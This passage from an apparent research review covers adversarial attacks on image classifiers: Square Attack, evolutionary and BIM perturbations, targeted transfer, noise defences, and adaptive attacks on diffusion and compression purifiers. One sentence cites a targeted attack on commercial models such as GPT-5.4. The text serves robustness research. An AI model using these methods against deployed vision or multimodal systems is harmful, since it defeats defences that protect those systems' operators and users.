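Square Attack can nearly match or beat attacks that use gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the best white-box attack reduced accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with up to 20,000 queries in each of 50 runs. Under an L2 limit of 2.5 on the same network, PGD with 100 random starts left accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack left it at 2.4%. PGD did worse because it followed gradients that were a poor guide to adversarial examples, whereas Square Attack compares only the network's output scores.

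### An evolutionary attack beside BIM

*Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2022) compares BIM, which uses gradients, with a query-based evolutionary attack on ten ImageNet networks to find out whether their perturbations look different. The evolutionary attack starts with many identical copies of an image. It changes and recombines them at random, and favours the copies for which the network assigns the highest probability to a chosen wrong label.

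Both attacks were limited to perturbations of at most 8 levels and had to reach a probability of at least 99.9% for the chosen label. BIM took five steps of 2 levels, and the evolutionary attack could run for up to 103,000 generations. Of 1,000 attempts each, BIM succeeded in 549 and the evolutionary attack in 716. Chitic and colleagues analysed the 437 cases in which both succeeded.

Most of BIM's changes were small, while the evolutionary attack's were spread almost evenly over the permitted range. The evolutionary attack left 9.3% of the values unchanged. BIM changed every value, but this may only reflect its settings, since five steps of 2, each up or down, can't add up to zero.

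The two kinds of perturbation were probably similar in L2 size. If BIM's signs were coin tosses, 62.5% of the values would end 2 levels from the original, 31.25% would end 6 levels away and the rest would reach the limit, giving a root-mean-square change of 4.2 levels. An even spread with 9.3% of values unchanged gives 4.4 levels. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the images behaved differently.

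The evolutionary perturbations were close to white noise, with all frequencies about equally strong, whereas BIM's were mainly low-frequency. The BIM result fits the earlier evidence that gradients on ImageNet networks favour low and middle frequencies. Chitic and colleagues then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the attacked images. For both attacks, the low frequencies mattered most for the wrong label. But removing some bands usually returned the evolutionary images to their original label, while BIM images kept the chosen label without those bands.

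They also cut the images into square patches and shuffled them. This leaves the perturbation intact within each patch but destroys the larger arrangement. The table gives the percentage of images with each label after shuffling.

| Number of patches | Original label, clean | Original label, evolutionary | Original label, BIM | Chosen label, evolutionary | Chosen label, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
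| 4 | 88.4 | 62.3 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 41.8 |
| 16 | 67.6 | 39.3 | 15.8 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 49 | 18.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With four patches, shuffling restored the original label for nearly three times as many evolutionary images as BIM images. When the researchers copied one patch at a time from an attacked image to its clean version, almost every patch raised the probability of the chosen label. BIM's patches usually had the larger effect, but no single patch changed the label.

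The attacks also changed texture, though this doesn't seem to be how they fool the networks. On images made to fool ResNet-50, BagNet-17, a classifier that relies heavily on texture, lowered its average probability for the original label by 0.15 with the evolutionary attack and 0.22 with BIM. Its average probability for the target label rose by only about 0.0003 and 0.001, respectively. Both attacks therefore weakened the original texture without adding much of the target's.

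Neither attack transferred well. Other networks gave the chosen label to 5.4% of BIM images and to none of the evolutionary images. They gave a third label to 3.2% and 5.5% respectively, but part of this may be ordinary error, because the networks labelled only 97% of the clean starting images as expected. In a typical example, tripling the evolutionary perturbation didn't make it transfer, but strengthening the BIM perturbation eventually did cause other networks to make mistakes.

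### Does ending near the boundary make recovery easy?

Attacks that stop at the boundary seem easy to undo, since a slight push in the right direction restores the label. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, argue that even weak noise can move such an image back across. But with a flat boundary, noise is as likely to push the image further in as to push it out. If the image lies a distance $m$ beyond the boundary and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per value, the chance of recovery is

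$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This never exceeds one half, however close the image is. A filter that weakens the perturbation can do much better. If an attack goes only 2% further than necessary, removing 3% of its effect restores the label every time.

Real decision boundaries are curved, which can help the defender. The Boundary Attack shortens its sideways moves when too few of them keep the wrong label, so a random move larger than these should restore the correct label more than half the time. A one-pixel shift undid nearly all of Xie and colleagues' DeepFool attacks, which is consistent with this.

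Rounding may also undo some Boundary Attack images when they are saved, since their typical change on ResNet-50 was only 0.08 of a level.

Square Attack's perturbations use the full L∞ budget, but the attack stops at the first wrong label, and a single square rarely changes the scores much. Its images should therefore be only just misclassified, although perturbations this large usually cause more confident errors. Applying blur or noise to these images would show whether the size of the perturbation or the margin of misclassification matters more for recovering the correct label.

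Few experiments seem to apply defences to finished images from query-based attacks. In *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost tested an evolutionary attack on a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10. The attack had to raise the network's probability for a chosen wrong label to 95%, so its images didn't end at the decision boundary either.

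The filters differed in how well they undid the attack. After sharpening with an unsharp mask, 95% of the attacked images still had the chosen label, as expected, since sharpening strengthens fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Gaussian blur and a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its surroundings, were more effective. A median filter followed by an unsharp mask worked especially well.

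That advantage largely disappeared when the search took the combined filter into account. Chitic and colleagues required the images to fool the network both with and without the filter, and 88% of 4,500 attacks succeeded. Between 83% and 89% of the resulting images were still misclassified after the median filter or the unsharp mask alone, but only 23% were after Gaussian blur.

Closeness to the boundary probably makes recovery easier, but it isn't the only cause of fragility. In the ImageNet comparison, shuffling restored most evolutionary images even though the networks had given the wrong label a probability of at least 99.9%. BIM images were harder to restore, perhaps because of their low-frequency pattern. They may also have ended further past the boundary, since the evolutionary attack stopped once it reached 99.9%, whereas BIM always completed its five steps. With two competing labels,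 99.9% corresponds to a score lead of 6.9 and 99.9999% to a lead of 13.8, so nearly equal probabilities can correspond to very different score leads.

### Noise that disrupts the search

A defence can also stop a query-based attack from finding a perturbation. Byun and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to every image the model receives. An attacker who tries to compare the outputs at 1.000 and 1.001 might then get the outputs at 1.080 and 0.971, whose difference is almost useless for estimating the slope between the two intended points.

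For a nearly linear loss with gradient $g$, the attacker measures

$$\ell(x + \beta u + \eta_1) - \ell(x + \eta_2) \approx \beta\, g^\top u + g^\top(\eta_1 - \eta_2).$$

If the entries of $u$ have standard deviation 1 and those of the noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have standard deviation $\sigma$, the useful part is typically about $\beta\|g\|_2$ in size and the error is about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\|g\|_2$. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the error is 14 times larger than the useful part. The attacker would have to average about 200 repeats of each measurement to reduce the error to the size of the useful part.

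The effect of the noise depends on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\beta$, not on the amount of noise alone. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a fuller analysis that also covers attackers who adapt to the noise. They suggest fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that the defender can add more noise without losing as much accuracy on clean ones.

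Weak noise reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests by Byun and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.13% of clean ImageNet images without noise, 75.47% with $\sigma = 0.01$ (about 2.6 levels) and 73.91% with $\sigma = 0.02$. Random resizing and padding reduced accuracy to 74.26%. Byun and colleagues report that the noise defended well against eight query-based attacks, four of which used only labels.

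This contradicts Brendel and colleagues' expectation that decision-based attacks would cope better with randomness in the model. Near the boundary, noise can make a correctly labelled image look misclassified for one query. The basic Boundary Attack would accept that image and continue from it without checking it again. Noise also disrupts attacks that locate the boundary by binary search, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half.

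An adaptive attacker can counter the noise by averaging several queries or making larger changes, but averaging uses up queries, and larger changes make the slope estimate less accurate when the loss is curved. Byun and colleagues add that the average output under noise differs from the output without it. For the function $F(x) = x^\top x$ with $n$ inputs, noise raises the average by $n\sigma^2$, which is about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image at $\sigma = 0.01$. But this increase is the same everywhere, so it does not change the slopes, and the attacker needs to fool the model with its noise anyway.

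Square Attack makes large changes. At a budget of 12.75 levels, a new square can move a value by 25.5 levels, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise at $\sigma = 0.01$. By the ratio argument, this noise should disturb Square Attack less than it disturbs an attack that measures tiny differences.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a defence that averaged the network's output over randomly chosen points around the image. PGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ left accuracy at 76.1% on ImageNet and 88.4% on CIFAR-10, but Square Attack reduced it to 0.4% and 15.8%. The averaging may have made the scores steady enough to guide a search, even though the defence misled PGD.

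Noise that stops a query-based search may not make the network any harder to fool with a perturbation found another way. Byun and colleagues accept that weak noise offers little protection against white-box attacks, and an attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute network avoids the noisy queries.

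## Targeted attacks: forcing a chosen wrong label

The evolutionary attack on ImageNet networks had to produce one particular wrong label, whereas most of the other attacks succeeded if they produced any wrong label. Choosing the label in advance gives the attacker more control, but it usually requires a larger perturbation and makes the attack less likely to work on a second network. It also makes it harder to judge whether a defence has undone the attack, because the defence can remove the chosen label without restoring the correct one.

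### The nearest wrong label

Let $d_t$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives image $x$ the wrong label $t$:

$$d_t = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) = t\}.$$

A perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label is also a successful untargeted attack. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest over all possible targets:

$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t.$$

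Suppose a picture of a dog is 2 units from the nearest image that the classifier labels "wolf", 3 units from the nearest "fox" and 5 units from the nearest "aeroplane". An untargeted attack needs to change the picture by 2 units, the smallest of these distances. A targeted attack needs at least that much. It takes 2, 3 or 5 units depending on the label, or 3.3 on average if the attacker picks one of the three at random.

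Attacks don't always find the smallest perturbation, so a thorough targeted attack can still find a smaller one than an untargeted attack does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of targeting every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) targeted every wrong label in turn on images of handwritten digits. Their perturbations were slightly smaller than those of DeepFool and PGD, but they attribute this to other features of their attack.

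They also recorded which wrong digit was nearest for 1,000 images. A 4 most often became a 9 (64% of cases), and a 3 most often became a 5 (57%). The nearest label also depended on which changes they allowed. A 9 most often became a 7 (42%) when the attack could alter any pixel, but a 4 (63%) when it could alter only the ink.

### How much further away the hardest label is

Carlini and Wagner measured the size of CW's perturbations for the easiest, average and hardest target labels. They used three versions of the attack, which respectively minimise the L2 size, the L∞ size and the number of changed pixels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they targeted every wrong label, and on ImageNet they sampled 100 labels to save time. Every attack succeeded. The table shows mean perturbation sizes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

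| Measure | Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Pixels changed | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| Pixels changed | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
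| Pixels changed | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In L2, the hardest target label needed a perturbation 1.9 times as large as the easiest on MNIST, 3.0 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 times on ImageNet. ImageNet has far more labels, so the gap between its easiest and hardest targets should be larger even if a typical label is no harder to reach. The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably too high, because the network mislabelled 20% of those images, and an image it already gets wrong needs no change in the easiest case. If those images were counted as zero, the others averaged about 0.21 in the easiest case, and the ratio falls to 2.4.

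Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level out of 255 (an L∞ size of about 0.004), can give an ImageNet picture any desired label. Their averages don't support this for every target, because random targets needed 1.5 levels on average and the hardest needed 2.6.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, chose targets by the probabilities that the network gave them on the clean image. For each of 100 ImageNet pictures, they targeted the likeliest wrong label (top-2), a random one and the least likely one. All the attacks succeeded, with these mean L2 sizes:

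| Network | Attack | Top-2 | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | CW | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 |
| Inception v3 | I-FGSM | 2.073 | 2.261 | 2.244 |
| ResNet-50 | CW | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 1.682 | 2.098 | 2.410 |
| MobileNet | CW | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |
| MobileNet | I-FGSM | 1.771 | 2.066 | 2.195 |

With CW, forcing the least likely label took a perturbation 2.2 to 4.4 times as large as forcing the top-2 label. With I-FGSM, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.4, mainly because the smallest budget the researchers tried, 0.01 or about 2.6 levels, was more than easy targets would have needed. They tried eight budgets and kept the best for each image.

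The least likely label isn't always the hardest to reach. On Inception v3, it needed a perturbation only 6% larger than a random label did, while Carlini and Wagner's hardest target needed one 2.3 times as large as a random target. A small perturbation can reach a label with a very low probability if the label's score rises quickly as the image changes.

Weng and colleagues ran these attacks to evaluate CLEVER, their measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It estimates a lower limit on $d_t$:

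$$\frac{Z_y(x) - Z_t(x)}{L_t}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct label's score over the target's, and $L_t$ is the steepest slope of that lead near the image. If the lead is 6 and can shrink by at most 3 per unit of perturbation, no perturbation smaller than 2 can reach the target. DeepFool uses a similar ratio, but with the slope at the image itself. On ResNet-50, the estimated L2 limit was 0.134 for the top-2 label, 0.299 for a random label and 0.357 for the least likely one, the same ranking as for CW. The estimate of $L_t$ comes from sampled gradients, so the limit isn't guaranteed. For 15% to 25% of images on Inception v3, depending on the target, the estimated limit was larger than the perturbation CW found.

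The I-FGSM results also help answer the earlier question of how large an iterative perturbation is in L2 when it has the same budget as FGSM. For top-2 targets on ResNet-50, the mean L∞ size was 0.010, so nearly all the images must have used the smallest budget. FGSM at that budget would have an L2 size of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$. The L2 size of I-FGSM after 50 steps was 1.68, or 43% of that. The ratio will vary with the step size and the loss, but perturbations with the same budget can differ twofold in L2 size.

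### Why one step usually misses the target

FGSM can also target a chosen label by moving the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Carlini and Wagner compared it with an iterative version close to BIM, and fitted $\varepsilon$ to each image. The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen label, and the mean L∞ size of the perturbation when it did.

| Dataset and target | FGSM success | FGSM size | Iterative success | Iterative size |
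|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | – | 100% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 1% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, random | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0% | – | 98% | 0.03 |

Both attacks succeeded on every ImageNet picture when any wrong label counted as success. With a random target label, FGSM failed at every $\varepsilon$ on 98% of pictures. The means include only successes, so FGSM's 0.064 covers just the other 2%, and it is still more than six times the iterative attack's mean.

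A larger step doesn't help if another wrong label keeps a higher score than the target. Suppose the scores for a picture are 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 4 for the target, "aeroplane". Each unit along FGSM's direction lowers "dog" by 2, raises "wolf" by 1.2 and raises "aeroplane" by 1. "Wolf" overtakes "dog" after 1.25 units, but "aeroplane" never overtakes "wolf", however large the step.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each rival label by its current probability. At the start, "wolf" has a probability of about 2%, so FGSM puts little weight on lowering its score. An iterative attack computes a new gradient once "wolf" has become the most probable label, and the next step lowers its score. ImageNet has 998 labels besides the correct one and the target, which may be why the one-step attack did so much worse there.

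### When the second network gives a different wrong label

Attackers who can't see the target network's gradients also need the chosen label to transfer from the networks they can see. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to study this on large networks and a large dataset. Untargeted examples that fooled other networks were easy to find, but a chosen wrong label rarely transferred. Attacking several networks at once made it transfer more often, and Liu and colleagues used such images to fool a black-box image classification system.

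An attack can fail to produce its target label on a second network and still cause a mistake, so *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports two rates. One is the share of images fooling the first network that also fool the second, whatever wrong label it gives. The other is the share of images given the target label by the first network that also get it from the second.

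The second rate should be lower because a wrong label need not be the target. If the second network's mistakes were random, one in nine would match the target on CIFAR-10 and one in 999 on ImageNet. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that attacks transfer less well the more precisely the attacker specifies the output. In speech recognition, an attacker who wants a particular five-word sentence is choosing from about $10^{26}$ possibilities, which may explain why such attacks rarely transfer.

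Transfer rates also vary widely between images, which averages don't show. In an experiment in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), the expected rate of targeted transfer averaged 2%, and no starting image had a rate above 60%. The paper concludes that it is difficult to predict whether a given adversarial example will transfer.

### Hundreds of steps and a different loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that earlier researchers had made targeted transfer look harder than it is. Most had run their attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer kept improving long after untargeted transfer had levelled off. Comparing targeted attacks at 20 steps could therefore be misleading, because they were all still improving. Later papers, including *Enhancing the Self-Universality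 for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), report results after 300 steps.

More steps helped most when combined with random resizing and padding. Resizing and padding alone already gave substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum alone made little difference. Zhao and colleagues explain that momentum steadies the direction of the steps but doesn't point them more accurately towards the chosen label.

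They also replaced cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the target, with the target's raw score. This made the attacks much stronger, enough to beat methods that train extra networks for each target label. This supports Ozbulak and colleagues' expectation that cross-entropy examples would transfer less well. CW's margin loss, which also uses raw scores, did consistently worse than the target's score alone.

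The fading gradient can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign, so their steps don't shrink until the gradient rounds to zero. The gradient's direction probably matters too, since using cross-entropy also lowers the scores of the most likely other classes, while using the raw score only raises the target's.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) supports part of this account. It keeps cross-entropy but first divides all the scores by 5. With two labels and a lead of 20, ordinary cross-entropy gives the rival a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is effectively zero in single precision. After the division, the rival has 1.8%, so there is still a gradient to follow. With this change, networks trained to generate targeted perturbations reached an average success rate of 91.98% on ImageNet, so cross-entropy can work well if its gradient does not vanish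 so early.

How well a targeted attack transfers still depends heavily on both the network it was made on and the second network it is tried against. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts from a finished targeted perturbation, fine-tunes it and averages the results along the way. The table shows how often the second network gave the chosen label.

| Attacked network → unseen network | Cross-entropy | With averaged fine-tuning |
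|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 11.3% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception v3 | 2.3% | 16.2% |

Vision transformers, which are built differently from the convolutional networks above, are also hard to fool into giving a chosen label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) aims for the target label in separate parts of the image as well as in the whole. With images crafted on ResNet-50, it raised the raw-score attack's average success on three transformer-based networks from 8.2% to 18.3%. Its success on the individual networks ranged from 9.2% to 32.2%. The 2026 attack on commercial models such as GPT-5.4, described earlier, reached 60.0% after 300 steps, but the two results aren't comparable because the targets and models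 were different.

Extra steps made an untargeted I-FGSM perturbation from a single source network transfer less well, but a targeted attack with random resizing and a suitable loss needs hundreds of steps to transfer best. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their perturbations contained recognisable features of the target class. Other networks are more likely to respond to such features than to details specific to the attacked network.

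### Are targeted attacks easier to undo?

Mustafa and colleagues did not test targeted attacks because they considered them easier to defend against. They say such attacks tend to overfit the attacked network, citing Carlini and Wagner's paper on CW, but report no targeted results of their own. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful because any wrong label will do. Their transfer test also shows that perturbations transfer better to other networks when the attacker requires the wrong label to win by a larger margin.

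After a defence, the classifier may give a targeted image the correct label, the attacker's chosen label or a third label. "Easier to defend against" could therefore mean that the classifier no longer gives the chosen label, or that it gives the correct one again. Mustafa and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the classifier gives the correct label again.

Suppose the straight path from the dog picture to the nearest "aeroplane" image enters the "fox" region after 3.5 units and the "aeroplane" region after 5. A minimum-size targeted attack stops at 5 units, and a filter that removes 10% of the perturbation brings the image back to 4.5, where the label is "fox". The attack has then missed its target, but the defender must remove more than 30% of the perturbation to restore "dog". An untargeted attack that stops just past the "wolf" boundary, at 2 units, is easier to undo, because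 removing even a small part of its perturbation restores "dog".

A fixed budget can reverse the order. Suppose both attacks move 6 units in a straight line. The untargeted one ends 4 units past the "wolf" boundary, so the defender must remove two thirds of the perturbation to restore "dog". The targeted one ends only 1 unit inside the "aeroplane" region, so removing 17% is enough to lose the target, and removing 42% restores "dog". Reaching a distant target uses more of the budget, which leaves less margin against a filter.

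The 2016 photograph experiment fits the fixed-budget case. At the same budget, printing and photographing restored the correct label far more often for least-likely-class images than for BIM images. These are true recoveries, so they support Mustafa and colleagues' claim for that kind of attack. But the attack used a cross-entropy loss, at most 20 steps and a target chosen for its low probability, all of which probably made it fragile.

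In the patch-shuffling experiment, cutting targeted BIM images into four patches and rearranging them removed the chosen label from 58.2% of the images but restored the original label in only 22.3%. The remaining 35.9% lost the chosen label but got a third one. Shuffling also changed the label of 11.6% of clean images, so it caused some of these third labels itself. Even so, counting only the images that lost the chosen label would make shuffling look more than twice as effective against BIM as it was.

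Targeted attacks don't always overfit, either. With hundreds of steps and random resizing, they can transfer well between some networks, and perturbations that transfer well often survive changes to the image too. This is only indirect evidence about filters. A direct test would run targeted and untargeted versions of the same attack on the same images, with the same budget and number of steps, and count how many images had each of the three outcomes after the defence.

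Success rates on commercial systems need the same care, because these systems often return several labels at once. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) attacked Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, with 500 images made using ResNet-50. It counted an attack as successful if the target label or one with a similar meaning appeared among the ten labels returned. Its method succeeded on 342 images, compared with 232 for the attack it built on. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) counted only labels with a confidence above 50%, and its best attack succeeded on 50 of 100 images. Neither test required the correct label to disappear, so the service could still have returned it when an attack counted as successful.

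## Generative purification: recovery when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the recovery rates reported so far, for both targeted and untargeted attacks, come from attacks that ignored the defence. Accuracy can fall a long way when the attack is adaptive, meaning that it takes the defence into account. This is especially clear for generative purification, in which a network that has learned what ordinary images look like redraws the attacked image to resemble one. On CIFAR-10, one such defence gave a classifier 66.94% accuracy against an attack that ignored the defence and 6.08% against an adaptive one.

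### Adding noise and removing it

Purification usually takes three steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to the image to cover the perturbation.
2. Use the generative model to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, use a score network for the second step. The score $s(y)$ of a noisy image $y$ is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability density, so it gives the direction in which the image most quickly becomes more typical. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate of the clean image with the smallest expected squared error is

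$$y + \sigma^2 s(y).$$

Suppose a pixel value in clean images is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise also has standard deviation 0.1. For an observed value of 0.7, the score is $-(0.7 - 0.5)/0.02 = -10$, and the estimate is $0.7 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.6$.

The network is trained to make such estimates from noisy photographs, without any adversarial images. Purification moves the image along the score in a few small steps, whereas similar earlier methods typically needed more than 1,000. Because the added noise is random, Yoon and colleagues purify each image ten times and average the classifier's outputs.

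### How much noise to add

More noise masks more of the perturbation but also removes more of the image detail. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier at $\varepsilon = 8$, with noise levels on the 0-to-1 scale. The adaptive attack took 40 steps.

| Noise level | Clean images | Defence-blind PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
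| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 85.74% | 67.36% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 78.89% | 69.06% |
| 0.35 | 79.44% | 77.54% | 69.70% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

Without purification, the classifier scored 95.80% on clean images and 0% under PGD. Since PGD fooled it on every image, accuracy after purification is almost the same as recovery here. At a noise level of 0.10, the defence recovered about nine in ten images. (The paper's main results give slightly lower defence-blind figures, 85.45% at 0.10 and 80.24% at 0.25.)

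A defender who tested only the defence-blind attack would choose a noise level of 0.10, but accuracy under the adaptive attack is highest at 0.25. Noise at 0.25 typically changes a pixel value by 64, while the adversarial perturbation changes it by at most 8.

Even so, the noise does not hide the perturbation completely. Along any single direction in the space of images, it has a standard deviation of only 0.25. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels has an L2 size of

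$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

which is seven times larger. The noisy image therefore still contains a clear trace of the perturbation. Recovery depends on the generative model removing that pattern along with the noise, and an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that it keeps.

Yoon and colleagues also tried adding noise only to images that looked attacked. They detected these by the size of the score, which is usually larger for attacked images. This raised accuracy on clean images from 86.14% to 95.74% and left accuracy under adaptive attack almost unchanged at 69.85%. The detector is less useful against an attack that also keeps the score small.

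### What a step costs the attacker

An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the loss through both the purifier and the classifier. The purifier may involve too many calculations to backpropagate through, and its output changes from one run to the next. Attackers therefore approximate the gradient and average it over several random runs.

The simplest approximation runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier were the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Yoon and colleagues used this approximation for the adaptive results above, with 15 random draws of noise per step. An attack with $T$ steps and $K$ draws per step needs $T \times K$ gradients, so the number of steps alone understates the computation it requires. The next table shows accuracy at a noise level of 0.25.

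| Steps | Draws per step | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 76.46% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 72.90% |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 70.01% |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 69.71% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 67.60% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while increasing the number of draws from 15 to 50 at 40 steps lowered it by 2.4 points. Averaging over draws helps the attack because the gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's noise.

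More gradients don't help much if the approximation itself is poor. Yoon and colleagues tested a version of their defence without added noise and found 76.87% accuracy under an adaptive attack that used the identity approximation. A query-based attack reduced accuracy to 47.6%, so that version was much less robust than the adaptive result had suggested. With noise at 0.25, the query-based attack was weaker than the adaptive attack and left accuracy at 80.80%.

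### The 2023 re-evaluation of diffusion purification

Diffusion models remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) uses 100 steps for each CIFAR-10 image, too many to backpropagate through in the memory available. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim computed the gradient through a shorter substitute that removes the same amount of noise in 20 steps, then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence.

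They also re-evaluated the 2021 score-based defence, which is short enough to compute exact gradients through, and GDMP, which purifies each image four times with a diffusion model. They tested both on 512 CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 8$. PGD ran for 200 steps and the attack using the identity approximation ran for 100, both with 20 random draws per step.

| Defence | Clean images | Identity approximation | PGD through the defence or substitute |
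|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based (2021) | 85.66% | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |

PGD's doubled step count is unlikely to explain gaps of 33 to 52 points, since extra steps made little difference against the score-based defence. Gradient quality seems to matter much more. DiffPure's accuracy was 50.12% when the substitute used 10 denoising steps instead of 20, and 62.93% when it used 4. With the same number of PGD steps and draws, the gradient method in DiffPure's original evaluation, which relies on a numerical equation solver, left accuracy at 74.38%.

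AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for this kind of defence.

A weak adaptive test can also make a harmful design choice look harmless. GDMP guides the purified image towards the attacked one to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two measures of similarity between the two images, mean squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure.

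| Guidance | Clean images | Identity approximation | PGD through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves the defence's results in the first two columns, but it probably preserves the perturbation along with the content. The PGD results show how much this helps the attacker.

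Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. Its accuracy was 90.16% on clean images, 82.32% under DeepFool and 89.38% under Square Attack. PGD reduced it to 55.82%, still 9 points higher than DiffPure's.

Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%. Xie and colleagues had earlier found that random resizing improved a network trained on one-step examples, but their adaptive attack used FGSM, DeepFool and CW rather than PGD.

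PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws needs 4,000 gradients per image, and each one passes through every denoising step of the substitute. With 30 passes through the denoising network, one experiment would take almost ten days on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Lee and Kim therefore used only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, so their figures there may be too high. At $\varepsilon = 4$, DiffPure scored 38.71% and their own defence 42.15%.

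### Compression with plausible detail

Learned image compression is a much faster form of purification. One network reduces the image to a compact code and another rebuilds the image from it, without adding noise first. Some compression models are trained only to stay close to the original pixels. Others are trained for realism, so they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the real detail.

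*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on ImageNet. One of them, CRDR, can run with low or high realism. It took 1.5 seconds to process 100 images, compared with more than an hour for Lee and Kim's defence. It is also deterministic, so the attacker needs only one gradient per step. Its speed and determinism made it practical to run long white-box attacks on 5,000 images. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 with CRDR as its defence.

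| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4 | High realism, ε = 4 | Low realism, ε = 8 | High realism, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
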